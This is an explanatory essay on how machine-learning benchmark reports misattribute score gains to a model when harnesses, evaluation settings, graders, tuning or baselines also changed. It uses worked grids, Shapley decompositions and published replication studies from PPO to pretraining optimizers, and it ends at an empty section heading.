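# Crediting the model for other changes: how machine-learning reports misattribute gains

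## What a benchmark score depends on and how credit is misplaced

A benchmark is a fixed collection of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers use benchmarks to compare machine-learning systems, usually by giving each one a single percentage. A company that releases a new language model tends to print its percentage beside an older model's. The difference measures how much the model improved only if nothing else changed between the two tests, and quite often something else did. Most readers nevertheless attribute the whole difference to the model.

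Strictly speaking, the model is the trained network, a set of numerical weights that turns input text into output text. On its own it answers one prompt and stops. Longer work, such as fixing a bug in a big program, needs a harness, which is software that gives the model its prompts and tools, keeps a memory of earlier steps, retries after errors and ends the run. Many engineers call this a scaffold. Hugging Face's glossary *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) gives the common formula as agent = model + harness. A test of an agent therefore tests the harness and the model working together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

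The evaluation settings are the tester's other choices: the wording of the prompt, the answer format, the randomness of sampling, the limits on attempts and length, and the grading method. These can affect a score considerably even when they seem minor. In an example from Anthropic, an agent succeeds on 75% of its tries. The same agent scores about 42% if the tester requires three successes in three tries, and about 98% if one success in three is enough.

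Researchers measure a gain against a baseline, which is an older or simpler system. To find out where the gain came from, they run an ablation, in which they remove or swap one component, leave everything else alone, and repeat the test.

### The inputs to a score

With these terms a score becomes a function of five inputs, plus some chance:

S = f(model, settings, harness, test set, grader)

The grader is broadly one of the settings, but it causes enough trouble to be treated separately. In December 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently, examined how such choices affect scores. It tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss with different prompts and sampling temperatures on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. The averages ranged from 74% to 80%, but with so few questions the differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs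 with identical settings varied about as much. Other choices had larger effects. On tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, the developer MiniMax reported a gap of 23 percentage points between its own programming interface and the standard one. The test set can also change while the benchmark keeps its name. OpenAI ran 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, when it evaluated its o3 and o4-mini models. On the same benchmark, changing the harness moved one model's score by up to 15 points.

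A leaderboard uses one harness and one grader but presents the result as a property of the model. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) worked out when this is legitimate, using ComtradeBench, a benchmark that had failed badly. The task was to download trade records from an unreliable data service, remove duplicates and submit a clean set. Two leading models, Kimi and Claude, both scored 97.5, while a simple script with no language model scored 96.8.

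The harness retried failed requests, fetched every page, deleted the duplicates and submitted the result, which left the models almost nothing to decide. The grader checked only the form of the submission and the agent's own report of what it had done, so invented records got the same mark as correct ones. Repairing the grader alone left every model tied, because the harness still made all the decisions. When the models made the decisions but the old grader was kept, it misgraded the differences between them. With both repairs, scores ranged from 0.974 for Claude Fable 5 to zero for two open models.

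ComtradeBench is an extreme and stylized case, but Zhang, Motaali and colleagues draw a more general condition from it, which is that the harness must leave to the model the decisions that a benchmark is meant to measure. If it doesn't, the tester can either return those decisions to the model or describe the score as the performance of the whole system.

### What counts as relabeling

Relabeling is the error of crediting a gain to the model or method when the evidence cannot separate it from another change. It has three conditions:

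1. More than one input to the score changed between the baseline and the new result.
2. Once the result was in, the report assigned the gain to one of those inputs.
3. No run isolated that input by changing it while the others stayed fixed.

A report makes this error when it credits the model with a gain without testing whether other changes produced it, even if the model did produce the whole gain. A report that credits "the new system" does not make this error, however many parts of the system are new.

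Researchers usually call this kind of mistaken credit "misattribution." Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use the term in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, where they argue that under current protocols for testing agents, models get credit for gains that come from harnesses. Earlier, in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) listed a "failure to identify the sources of empirical gains" among the field's bad habits. They suspected that peer review encourages it, because reviewers reward technical novelty while many real advances come from cleaner data or more careful tuning. A paper that proposes several tweaks and tests none of them separately can therefore look like more work than it is.

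Relabeling is not fraud, since every number in the report may be genuine. It also differs from contamination, which is the presence of test questions or answers in the training data. Relabeling can occur on a test that was not in any model's training data, and contamination makes a score a poor guide to ability even if the report claims no gain.

The practice most similar to misattributing gains is HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known". Kerr (1998), in *HARKing*, defined it as presenting a hypothesis suggested by the results as though it had come before them. Both practices attach an explanation to a finished result, but either can occur without the other. If a team writes down in advance that its new model will beat the old one, then also upgrades the harness and credits the model with the whole improvement, the credit is unsupported even though the team isn't HARKing.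 Another team might find a gain by accident, correctly trace its cause with careful ablations, and then engage in HARKing by writing the paper as if it had expected that cause all along.

Researchers disagree about how much harm HARKing does. *The Costs of HARKing* (Rubin, 2022) argues that critics have misconceived many of the harms or lack evidence for them, and that they overlook peer review and the public availability of data and materials. Even if this defense holds for HARKing, it applies poorly to relabeling, because a reader with open data can reconsider a hypothesis but still lacks the score from a run that never took place.

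### A worked example

Suppose a developer has an old model and a new one, and also an old harness and a new one. All four combinations have a score:

| | Old harness | New harness |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 50 | 60 |
| New model | 54 | 65 |

The announcement compares the old model in the old harness with the new model in the new harness and reports a gain of 15 points. Because both the model and the harness changed, this comparison can't show how much of the gain came from the model.

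One way to find out is to change the model first. The score goes from 50 to 54, so the model gets 4 points, and the later change of harness gets the remaining 11. Changing the harness first takes the score from 50 to 60, which gives the harness 10 points and leaves 5 for the model. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 15. They disagree because the two changes together bring 1 point more than the sum of their separate effects:

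15 − 4 − 10 = 1

That extra point is the interaction. It appears only when both changes are present, so neither owns it.

Economists have dealt with the same difficulty for decades, for instance when they divide a rise in inequality among its causes. A common remedy is to average each change's contribution over every possible order of the changes. This is called the Shapley decomposition, after a rule from game theory for sharing the proceeds of joint work. Here the model is credited with (4 + 5) / 2 = 4.5 points and the harness with (11 + 10) / 2 = 10.5. *A Practitioner's Note on the Shapley-Owen-Shorrocks Decomposition* (Audoly, McGee and colleagues, 2025) shows with a small algebraic example that when two causes interact, each is credited with half of the interaction.

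Biewen (2013), in *Additive Decompositions with Interaction Effects*, considers the averaging reasonable but prefers to report the interaction separately, which in this example means 4 for the model, 10 for the harness and 1 for the combination. This helps most when the interaction is large, as in East Germany after reunification in 1990, when unemployment rose steeply and the income gap between people with and without jobs widened. Adding the higher unemployment to the income structure of 1990 barely changes the distribution of incomes, because the unemployed were not much poorer than the employed. Under the income structure of a few years later, the same rise in unemployment has an enormous effect, so an average of the two effects describes neither situation.

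*CO-GRAFT* (2026) tested search agents with four roles, in all 16 ways of assigning each role to either the original model or a version trained by reinforcement learning (training by reward). With Llama-3.2-3B, using the trained version only for reasoning added 0.1 points. Yet reasoning's Shapley share, which averages its gain over every order of upgrading the roles, was 10.3 points, nearly all of it from combinations with other roles. With Qwen2.5-3B the corresponding figures were 18.8 and 20.6, so the order hardly mattered there. Saying that "reasoning contributed 10 points" to the Llama agent would be defensible as arithmetic, but it would badly mislead someone who planned to upgrade only that role.

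In the announcement, of course, the developer printed only the 50 and the 65. These two numbers fit any division of the credit. Each row below leaves them unchanged and supplies different values for the missing combinations:

| New model, old harness | Old model, new harness | Model's average share | Harness's average share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54 | 60 | 4.5 | 10.5 |
| 65 | 50 | 15 | 0 |
| 50 | 65 | 0 | 15 |
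| 50 | 50 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 45 | 70 | −5 | 20 |

In the last row, the new model is worse than the old one in either harness, yet the announcement would still read "up 15 points". Only the missing runs would reveal this, not more test questions or tighter error bars on the two published cells. Zhang, Xu and colleagues therefore treat the two-by-two grid as the smallest valid design for separating the model's effect from the harness's, with the task order, execution environment, evaluation script and stopping rules held constant.

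The grid grows quickly, however. If all five inputs changed, there would be 32 combinations to run and 120 orders to average over. Lipton and Steinhardt acknowledge that ablations can be impractical because they take too much compute. They also say that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that robustness checks and a close reading of errors can also help.

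An ablation can also mislead readers about what would improve a system, because removing a component can do great harm even when refining it would help little. *Agents that Matter* (2026) compared removing individual agents from a multi-agent system, replacing their models and improving their prompts. On LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, removing the agent that wrote the code caused a loss of more than 0.6 on the study's measure of credit in two of the arrangements, while improving its prompt produced a gain of only 0.02 to 0.03.

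Even when only the model changes, a comparison measures the model's effect in one particular harness. Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI agents, retells a case from a talk by the Anthropic engineer Marius Buleandra. A newer model beat its predecessor by nine points on a data-analysis test. Before announcing the result, Buleandra read the transcripts and found that the newer model habitually put a row limit on its database queries, which happened to avoid a defect in the harness. Fixing the defect removed most of the gain. This is an anecdote without published data, but it shows how a harness can favor one model because of a defect, even when the harness is held fixed.

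### Hidden gains and latent abilities

In the examples so far, the error made the new model look better than it was. An unsuitable harness or a faulty grader can also hide a real improvement. This happened in late 2025 on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of published scientific papers using the papers' code. The leaderboard *CORE-Bench Hard* lists two Anthropic models, Opus 4.1 and the newer Opus 4.5, in two harnesses: CORE-Agent, built by the benchmark's own team, and Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial coding agent.

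| | CORE-Agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.1 | 51.1% | 42.2% |
| Opus 4.5 | 42.2% | 77.8% |

A tester who used only CORE-Agent would have concluded that the newer model was nine points worse. Comparing the best entry for each model gives a gain of almost 27 points, yet changing only the model or only the harness lowered the score by nine. The Shapley split awards each change 13.3 points, which illustrates Biewen's complaint because the average hides an interaction of 44 points. Each combination was run only once, and nine points amount to four tasks out of 45, so the two declines may well be noise, though the jump to 78% is much harder to dismiss.

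The leaderboard's team, in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, was unsure of the cause. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions, useful to weaker models, may have held back a stronger one. If the tuning explanation is right, part of the apparent harness effect comes from the model's weights, which makes the two contributions harder to separate. The pairing also does not always have such an effect. METR (2026), a group that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found no significant difference between Claude Code and its own simple harness for Opus 4.5.

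Grading errors had also hidden some of the gain. After the team corrected them, the score for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code rose from 78% to 95%. According to Anthropic, one faulty rule rejected "96.12" because the stored answer was "96.124991…". Few people noticed such errors when the best agents scored around 20%, because weak agents rarely got far enough to run into them. A faulty grader therefore doesn't necessarily lower every model's score by the same number of points, and it may lower the best models' scores the most.

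These cases depend on the distinction between displayed and latent abilities. A model's displayed abilities are those it shows under particular settings and in a particular harness, while its latent abilities are those the same weights would show under better conditions. Elicitation means finding those conditions. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) treats an ability as latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the network's internal signals while it runs) can bring it out, and as absent if the model needs further training to acquire it.

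In the worked example, the old model scored 60 as soon as it had the new harness, so ten of the 15 announced points were available from a model that already existed. A reader who credits those points to the new model will date the advance too late. A low score is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability, because someone may still find a better prompt or harness. A high score doesn't always show that a model has the ability, either. ComtradeBench's harness lifted every model to the top by doing the task itself.

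One response is to stop equating ability with a single score. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines a capability as a stable pattern of performance over groups of similar test conditions, and treats one failed question as an observation that is not yet a diagnosis. *The Master Key Hypothesis* similarly requires performance to hold up when questions and prompts are slightly reworded. These definitions guard against lucky prompts and accidental failures, but the tester still decides which conditions belong in the group. The results in the CORE-Bench grid, for example, would look like a stable strength or an erratic one depending on whether the tester included CORE-Agent.

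### When the training data changed

Gains from new training data are harder to attribute than gains from a new harness. A developer can measure a harness's effect by running the old model in it and comparing its scores in the old and new harnesses. Training data, however, change the model's weights. If a developer adds thousands of exercises that resemble the test questions but don't include them, and the score rises, the gain belongs to the model in every harness, and no swap at test time will remove it.

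A report can still relabel a gain when describing it. Suppose a paper introduces a new training algorithm and also uses new training exercises. Crediting the algorithm would require at least one more training run, with the old algorithm on the new exercises, which can take far more computing than repeating a test. Or the report may say that the model has become better at reasoning, when the evidence shows only that it has become better at the type of question tested. Supporting the broader claim would require a different type of test, one that the training exercises do not resemble.

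It is also difficult to tell whether such training taught the model a new ability or taught it to apply an existing one in the format the test expects. The boundary in *The Master Key Hypothesis* settles this only when a better prompt brings out the ability in the old model, which shows that the ability was latent. If the ability appears only after training, it may have been absent before, or nobody may have found the right prompt.

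### The case for scoring the whole system

People use products in which a company has fitted the model and the harness to each other, rather than bare weights. If a product solves 65% of tasks where its predecessor solved 50%, users benefit from the 15-point gain whichever team produced it. One might therefore object that separating the model's contribution from the harness's is artificial. Zhang, Xu and colleagues accept this as an account of deployment, where improvements to a harness are real improvements. But they reply that readers also use the score for other purposes, such as ranking models or following the field's progress. These uses require knowing how much the model contributed, which the score alone does not show.

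The reply seems right, and the worked example shows how much it matters. For someone choosing between the two complete products, 15 points is the correct figure, and the grid adds nothing they need. But a firm that has built its own software around the old model, and whose software resembles the old harness, will gain about 4 points by switching to the new model and about 10 by keeping the old model and copying the new harness. The announced figure is wrong for both options, and it encourages the firm to switch models, which is the less useful one.

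Epoch AI considers a standard harness usually enough for comparing models. To assess what AI can do at its best, it recommends using the leading products, although this makes results harder to reproduce. Even a standard harness can suit one model better than another, as CORE-Agent did.

The whole-system view is weakest on questions about time. Someone who attributes a series of 15-point gains to better training and extrapolates from them is assuming, without having checked, that the next model will also come with a better harness. Someone who wants to know whether models already in circulation could do something dangerous needs the old model's score in the new harness, 60, which the announcement left out.

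## 2017 to 2021: replications that traced gains to tuning

When Lipton and Steinhardt complained in 2018 that papers fail to identify the sources of their gains, they had a recent example. Several papers had credited improvements in language models to new network designs. Researchers at DeepMind and Oxford then tuned old and new designs with equal care, and one from 1997 beat the newer ones. Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the numbers a researcher sets before training, such as the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights).

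Other groups made similar checks in image generation, reinforcement learning, recommendation and image search, and kept finding the same flaw. Papers compared a new method that its inventors had tuned heavily with an older one that nobody had tuned much, so the method and the tuning effort changed together. In the two-by-two grid, the missing cell was usually the old method with good tuning.

### Retuning the old designs

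*On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models* (Melis, Dyer and Blunsom, 2017) compared three designs. The oldest was the long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads text word by word and carries information forward from earlier words. The others were the recurrent highway network and NAS, a design picked by an automated search from thousands of candidates. All three had the same number of weights, and an automatic tuner chose the hyperparameters for each. The results below are perplexities on Penn Treebank, a small standard text collection. Perplexity is roughly the number of words a model is choosing between at each step, so lower is better.

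| Design | Earlier published result | After equal tuning, 24 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 (28 million weights) | 58.3 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 (24 million) | 62.2 |
| NAS | 64.0 (25 million) | 59.7 |

The LSTM moved from last place to first. Melis and colleagues retrained the best networks with new random starting weights and estimated that a gap of 1.0 is statistically robust. The LSTM led both rivals by more than that. On a second text collection, it led NAS by about four points and the highway network by about ten. On a third, where the models predicted single characters, the differences were small, but training was much shorter than in the original highway-network experiments.

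The highway network improved least, by about three points compared with the LSTM's eleven. Melis and colleagues suspected that its inventors had already tuned it extensively while developing it, and considered such tuning nearly unavoidable. They couldn't rule out that their own setup favored LSTMs, but *Regularizing and Optimizing LSTM Language Models* (2017) independently reached the same conclusion with a different optimizer and a plain LSTM that scored 57.3. This kind of check takes a lot of computation. The tuner needed about 1,500 trials for one four-layer LSTM.

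Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017), in *Are GANs Created Equal?*, did much the same for generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce images by training against a second network that tries to tell their output from real images. They gave seven variants nearly the same architecture and tried 100 random hyperparameter settings for each variant on each of four image collections. They then retrained the best setting 50 times with new seeds. They measured performance by Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (again, lower is better).

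Lucic and colleagues found no evidence that any variant consistently beat the "non-saturating" version from the original 2014 paper. One variant, the Wasserstein GAN, did somewhat better than the original in their results. Its average distance was about the same on the easiest collection (6.7 against 6.8) and lower on the other three, including 41 against 55 on photographs of faces. But that advantage required a wide hyperparameter search on every collection. When the researchers chose the hyperparameter ranges on one collection and reused them on the rest, the Wasserstein GAN's results worsened more than the original's.

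The size of the search matters because papers usually report the best result found. Suppose one random setting in 20 works well. A team that tries five settings has a 23% chance of finding a good one, while a team that tries 100 settings for the same method has a more than 99% chance. Lucic and colleagues saw "bad" variants overtake "good" ones when the "bad" variants had larger search budgets. They recommended reporting the distribution of best scores at each budget instead of a single best score.

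### Lucky seeds and unlike code

In reinforcement learning, or training by reward, chance alone can make one method appear better than another. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated running robot ten times with the TRPO algorithm, keeping the hyperparameters identical and changing only the random seed. They split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the groups was statistically significant on a standard test (t = −9.09, p = 0.0016).

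The experiment used only one of the 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, so it shows that such a false difference can arise, but not how often. Published work was exposed to this risk. According to *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018), every deep reinforcement learning paper that Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, as had their own paper.

The choice of code also made a large difference. Henderson and colleagues ran three public implementations of TRPO on the same robot with the same hyperparameters, and the average rewards were 1,939, 834 and 205. A new method that earned 1,500 would score lower than the first implementation but about seven times as high as the third.

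### The PPO ablation, step by step

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, worked out what such differences in code had contributed to the reputation of one famous algorithm, PPO. Its predecessor was TRPO. Both train a policy, the network that picks an agent's actions, and both try to keep each update small, because a large one can ruin what the agent has learned. TRPO does this with an explicit constraint on how far the new policy may differ from the old, which takes a lot of computing. PPO uses a cheaper device. For each action it takes ρ, the new policy's probability of that action divided by the old policy's, and A, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected. It then maximizes the average of

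min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" holds ρ between the two limits, so that pushing a good action's probability past the upper limit brings no further benefit. PPO earned higher rewards than TRPO, and it was widely believed that clipping was the reason.

Engstrom and colleagues read the standard PPO code and found nine details, none specific to PPO, that the PPO paper barely described or left out. The code rescaled and capped the rewards, normalized and capped the agent's observations, lowered the learning rate over time, clipped the value estimates (predictions of future reward), limited the size of the gradients, and used a particular activation function and method of setting the starting weights.

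"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested four details of PPO by switching them on and off: value clipping, reward scaling, special starting weights and a falling learning rate. PPO was trained with all 16 combinations on two simulated robots, using five seeds and a separate learning-rate search for each combination. Every detail except value clipping had a clear effect, and PPO reached its highest rewards only with the other three all switched on.

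Next they tested each algorithm with and without the implementation details. The original comparison did not include all of these combinations. Each number below is the average reward of at least 80 trained agents.

| Task | TRPO | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO with details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
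| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

Moving from plain TRPO to PPO with its implementation details gains 501 points on Walker2d, 470 on Hopper and 220 on Humanoid. The algorithm and the details can be changed in either order, and averaging each change's effect over both orders, as in the Shapley decomposition, attributes 408 of the 501 points on Walker2d and 397 of the 470 on Hopper to the details. On Humanoid, the details add 288 points, more than the whole gain, because switching the algorithm lowers the score by an average of 68.

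These averages hide large interactions. On Walker2d, switching from TRPO to PPO loses 56 points without the details and gains 242 with them. On Humanoid the pattern reverses, and with the details TRPO beats PPO by 224. Engstrom and colleagues concluded that the details often matter significantly more than the choice of algorithm. That seems right overall, but PPO's update does help on Walker2d when the details are included.

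"Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients" tested PPO's clipping by removing it and keeping a set of implementation details. Compared with full PPO, reward fell by 13% on Walker2d and 6% on Hopper, and rose slightly on Humanoid. On all three tasks, this version earned more reward than PPO with clipping but without those details.

Finally, they tested whether clipping keeps ρ within its limit, as people had assumed. At the start of each update the new and old policies are identical, so ρ equals 1 and the clipped objective has the same gradient as an unclipped one. How far the policy then moves depends on the optimizer and its learning rate. In the experiments, ρ regularly exceeded its limit with or without the details. The policies did stay close together by TRPO's measure, but that distance changed differently over training when the details were on. The "minor" details therefore affected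 how the algorithm worked as well as how much reward it earned.

A weakness of the study is its uneven tuning. PPO used the details as its public code configured them, whereas the experimenters searched over configurations for TRPO with details and for PPO without clipping. They disclosed the search and had no reference configuration to copy, but the uneven tuning favors their conclusion and may explain some of TRPO's surprising win on Humanoid. The comparison of PPO with and without its details is less affected, and there the details still add 557, 371 and 132 points.

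### What an ablation can miss

Engstrom and colleagues had enough compute for a full ablation of only four details, since testing all nine would have taken 512 combinations. To save compute, most researchers remove one component at a time from the finished system. This takes only nine extra runs for nine components, but it assumes that the components act independently.

Removing one component at a time can understate or overstate how much each contributes. If either of two components is enough to keep training from collapsing, removing just one has no effect, and a reader will conclude that neither matters, even though removing both would make training collapse. When two components work only as a pair, removing either eliminates the whole gain, so their measured contributions add up to twice the actual gain.

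How much a component appears to help also depends on the rest of the system. Melis and colleagues removed variational dropout, a technique that randomly disables connections during training, from several of their networks. Perplexity rose by 1.6 points in the small LSTM, 6.2 in the larger LSTM and 9.5 in the larger highway network, which had no other dropout between its layers.

A fair ablation also requires retuning the reduced system. A learning rate that suits the complete system may be wrong for the reduced one, and readers may then wrongly attribute the resulting drop in performance to the missing component. Engstrom and colleagues therefore searched for a new learning rate for every combination. Even then, ablating a new system doesn't test whether the older system it is compared with was any good.

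### Weak baselines passed from paper to paper

Lipton and Steinhardt cite a 2009 study of search engines by Armstrong and colleagues, which found that researchers kept comparing new methods with the same weak baselines and so reported a long series of improvements that never accumulated.

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, found a similar situation in recommender systems, which suggest products, films or articles. They collected 18 papers from leading conferences that proposed neural networks for recommendation, and could reproduce seven with the original code and data. Simple methods, such as recommending what similar users had liked, could often beat six of the seven. The seventh beat the simple methods but did not consistently beat a well-tuned linear model.

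The paper that introduced the "collaborative memory network", a recommendation model, reported that it outperformed every baseline but did not say how the baselines had been tuned. A replication tuned them and found that several simple methods outperformed the network on two of the three datasets. On the third, the network beat the tuned personalized methods, but a list of the most popular items, identical for every user, beat them all. That list had the right item in its top five 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the network.

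The tuning was not equal here either. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each simple method but kept the neural networks at their inventors' published hyperparameters, reasoning that the data and code were the same. A fresh search might have helped some of the networks. But the result held up in a larger follow-up. *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019) reported that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural systems.

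*A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) traced how one set of weak baselines spread. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, which is useful for searching by picture. Papers in the field often reported accuracy more than double that of the contrastive loss, a training objective from 2006. Some of the low figures for that baseline seem to go back to a 2016 paper whose implementation used only a fraction of the available image pairs. That paper also tested another classic objective, the triplet loss, with an important parameter set to 1, when the best value is around 0.1. Later authors mostly copied the numbers instead of rerunning the methods.

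A widely cited 2017 paper also used a stronger image network than its competitors. Before any metric learning, that network scored 48.7% on a standard set of bird photographs, against 41.1% for the competitors' network. The code for a 2019 paper froze part of the network during training. Its programmers noted that this added two points, but the paper didn't mention the freezing. Most papers also chose hyperparameters by their accuracy on the test set, which inflates the score of whichever method gets the most attempts.

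Musgrave and colleagues retrained 14 methods from 2006 to 2019 with the same network and search budget, chose hyperparameters without using the test images, and averaged ten runs of each method. The 2006 contrastive loss scored highest on the bird dataset, at 68.1%. It scored 81.8% on cars, against 85.5% for the best newer method, and 73.1% on products, against 76.2%. The best newer methods therefore improved on it by about three or four points on two of the three datasets, far less than a doubling.

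Testing every method under the same conditions can still put one at a disadvantage. All methods in the main experiments used a batch size of 32, and one of them, FastAP, came last on the bird dataset. With a batch size of 256, it performed about as well as the others.

### When the bundle is a real advance

Lipton and Steinhardt discuss the obvious defense of the criticized papers, that a system can be a breakthrough even if its inventors don't know why it works. The 2012 paper that started the boom in deep learning for images combined several techniques without ablations, and some of those techniques later turned out to be unnecessary. Its results were so important, and its experiments so expensive, that waiting for ablations might not have been worth it. Lipton and Steinhardt would rather see an idea published than withheld because it can't meet their standards.

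This defense holds for PPO. Its users got higher rewards than they had with TRPO, even though the explanation for the gain was wrong. Tuning can also be an advance in itself, as when the retuned LSTM set a record on Penn Treebank. But the wrong explanation hurt other researchers, because anyone who credited clipping with the gain had no reason to add PPO's code details to TRPO, where they would have raised the reward by 9% to 76%.

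The defense doesn't help much in metric learning or recommendation, where most of the advantage disappeared once someone tuned the old methods. A user who switched to a new method therefore gained little or nothing. The replications of these years thus found two errors. Some gains were real but came from an uncredited part of the package, while others existed mainly because the baseline was poorly tuned. Distinguishing the two requires a comparison with a properly tuned baseline.

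### Optimizers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since retuned baselines in newer areas, including language-model reasoning and pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a large model trains on general text. Pretraining uses an optimizer, a rule that adjusts the model's weights based on its measured errors. The standard optimizer is AdamW, and many papers have proposed replacements that supposedly train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast.

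*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) tested ten of these optimizers against a carefully tuned AdamW, on models with 0.1 to 1.2 billion weights. It defined speedup by the amount of training text needed to reach the same error. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (word fragments) and another optimizer needs 10 billion, the other optimizer's speedup is 1.4.

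None of the rivals trained models more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, and for the largest models the best speedup was about 1.1 times. Much of the difference from earlier claims came from the baseline. Many papers had borrowed AdamW's hyperparameters from the GPT-3 recipe, and changing only the learning rate made a small model train up to twice as fast, a gain as large as most of the claimed advances. Soap's inventors had tuned AdamW separately, and their published speedup was the closest to what Wen and colleagues measured.

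A shared recipe doesn't solve the problem, because optimizers need different hyperparameters. The best weight decay (a steady pull of the weights toward zero) was about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a rival optimizer. A tuned baseline can also mislead if another part of the setup is wrong. The paper introducing Sophia, another rival, tuned AdamW's learning rate properly, but its software didn't fully shuffle the training text, which made a much lower learning rate look best. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models under half a billion weights.

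A speedup of 1.1 would still save about 9% of the training text, which matters when training is very expensive. But Wen and colleagues measured the speedup in tokens, and some of the best optimizers also need more computing per step, up to about 10% in a good implementation, which could cancel nearly all of the saving. At 1.2 billion weights, the faster optimizers also brought no improvement on ordinary benchmarks, where AdamW averaged 67.2% and its best-known rival, Muon, averaged 67.0%. However, the developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, adopted a version of Muon, and Wen and colleagues did not test models that large.

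Careful tuning has not ended the disagreement. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) ranked the optimizers AdEMAMix and Mars above Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon ahead of Mars. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference largely to batch size, the amount of text a model processes before each update. The benchmark's most thoroughly tuned experiments used at most 0.1 million tokens per batch, while Wen and colleagues used at least 0.4 million, partly because the two teams had different hardware. If batch size does explain the difference, both rankings may be correct for their own conditions.

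Training length matters in a similar way. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* warns that some hyperparameters tuned on 2.1 billion tokens may no longer be best for a run of 16.8 billion. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026) lists nine groups of choices that a strong AdamW baseline should get right, from the learning rate to numerical precision, and asks for comparable tuning budgets for the optimizers being compared. Nobody can search every combination of these choices, so Wen and colleagues varied one hyperparameter at a time until no single change helped. This can miss improvements that require two changes at once, just as a one-at-a-time ablation can.

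### Accounting for a decade of algorithmic progress

The same questions arise when researchers try to explain a whole field's progress. Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made language-model pretraining 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which inventions had produced this gain. They measured compute-equivalent gain, which is 10 if a new method reaches the same error as the old one with a tenth of the computing.

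Small experiments accounted for only a fraction of the 22,000-fold gain. Multiplying the separate gains of the techniques tested suggested a factor of 21.7, but all of them together gave only 7.9 because their benefits overlapped. Adding published estimates for other techniques, such as better training data, brought the total to about 76.

Most of the rest, they argue, appears only at large scale. The main example is the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. In their experiments the Transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as efficient at a higher one. The trend implies a factor of about 350 at the computing budgets of 2023. A better split of the budget between model size and training data, along with some smaller improvements, brings the total to a factor of 3,360. The Transformer and the better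 split, the two changes that depend on scale, make up 88% of that total, measured in logarithms so that successive factors add up.

If this is right, much of the 22,000 comes from an interaction between algorithms and computing. Developers got the Transformer's full advantage only because they were also spending far more on training, and a developer with a small budget would have seen much slower progress. Attributing the whole gain to time or to a steady flow of new ideas leaves out this dependence on training budgets.

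The measured rate of progress also depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger Transformers with a "mixture of experts", a technique that uses only part of the network for each token. The efficiency advantage of these models over an LSTM grows by about 63% a year, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two.

The total of 3,360 is much less certain than the small-scale results. The Transformers in these scaling experiments had at most 29 million weights, and the extrapolation covers several orders of magnitude in compute, so a small error in the slope would change the total a lot. The earlier estimate is also 6.5 times as large. The gap might come from better data, inventions the study left out, or errors in the extrapolation.

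The largest gain Gundlach and colleagues report, from replacing LSTMs with Transformers, also depends on how well the LSTM was tuned. Like Melis and colleagues, they used matching learning-rate searches across designs, but they found very little research on how to scale LSTMs up, while Transformers have had years of it. They acknowledge that a thorough search at every size might improve the LSTM's results, which would reduce the Transformer's share of the credit.

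## 2021 to 2025: prompts, answer formats and test-like training data

In the 2010s, researchers usually trained every language model on a benchmark's own practice examples before testing it, so all the models had the same preparation. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, recount that after OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, testers began to put a few solved examples in the prompt instead of training the model. This took much less computation, but each tester had to choose a prompt and a way of reading the answer, while each developer chose its own training data. Any of these choices could differ between an old score and a new one.

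### Three scores for one model

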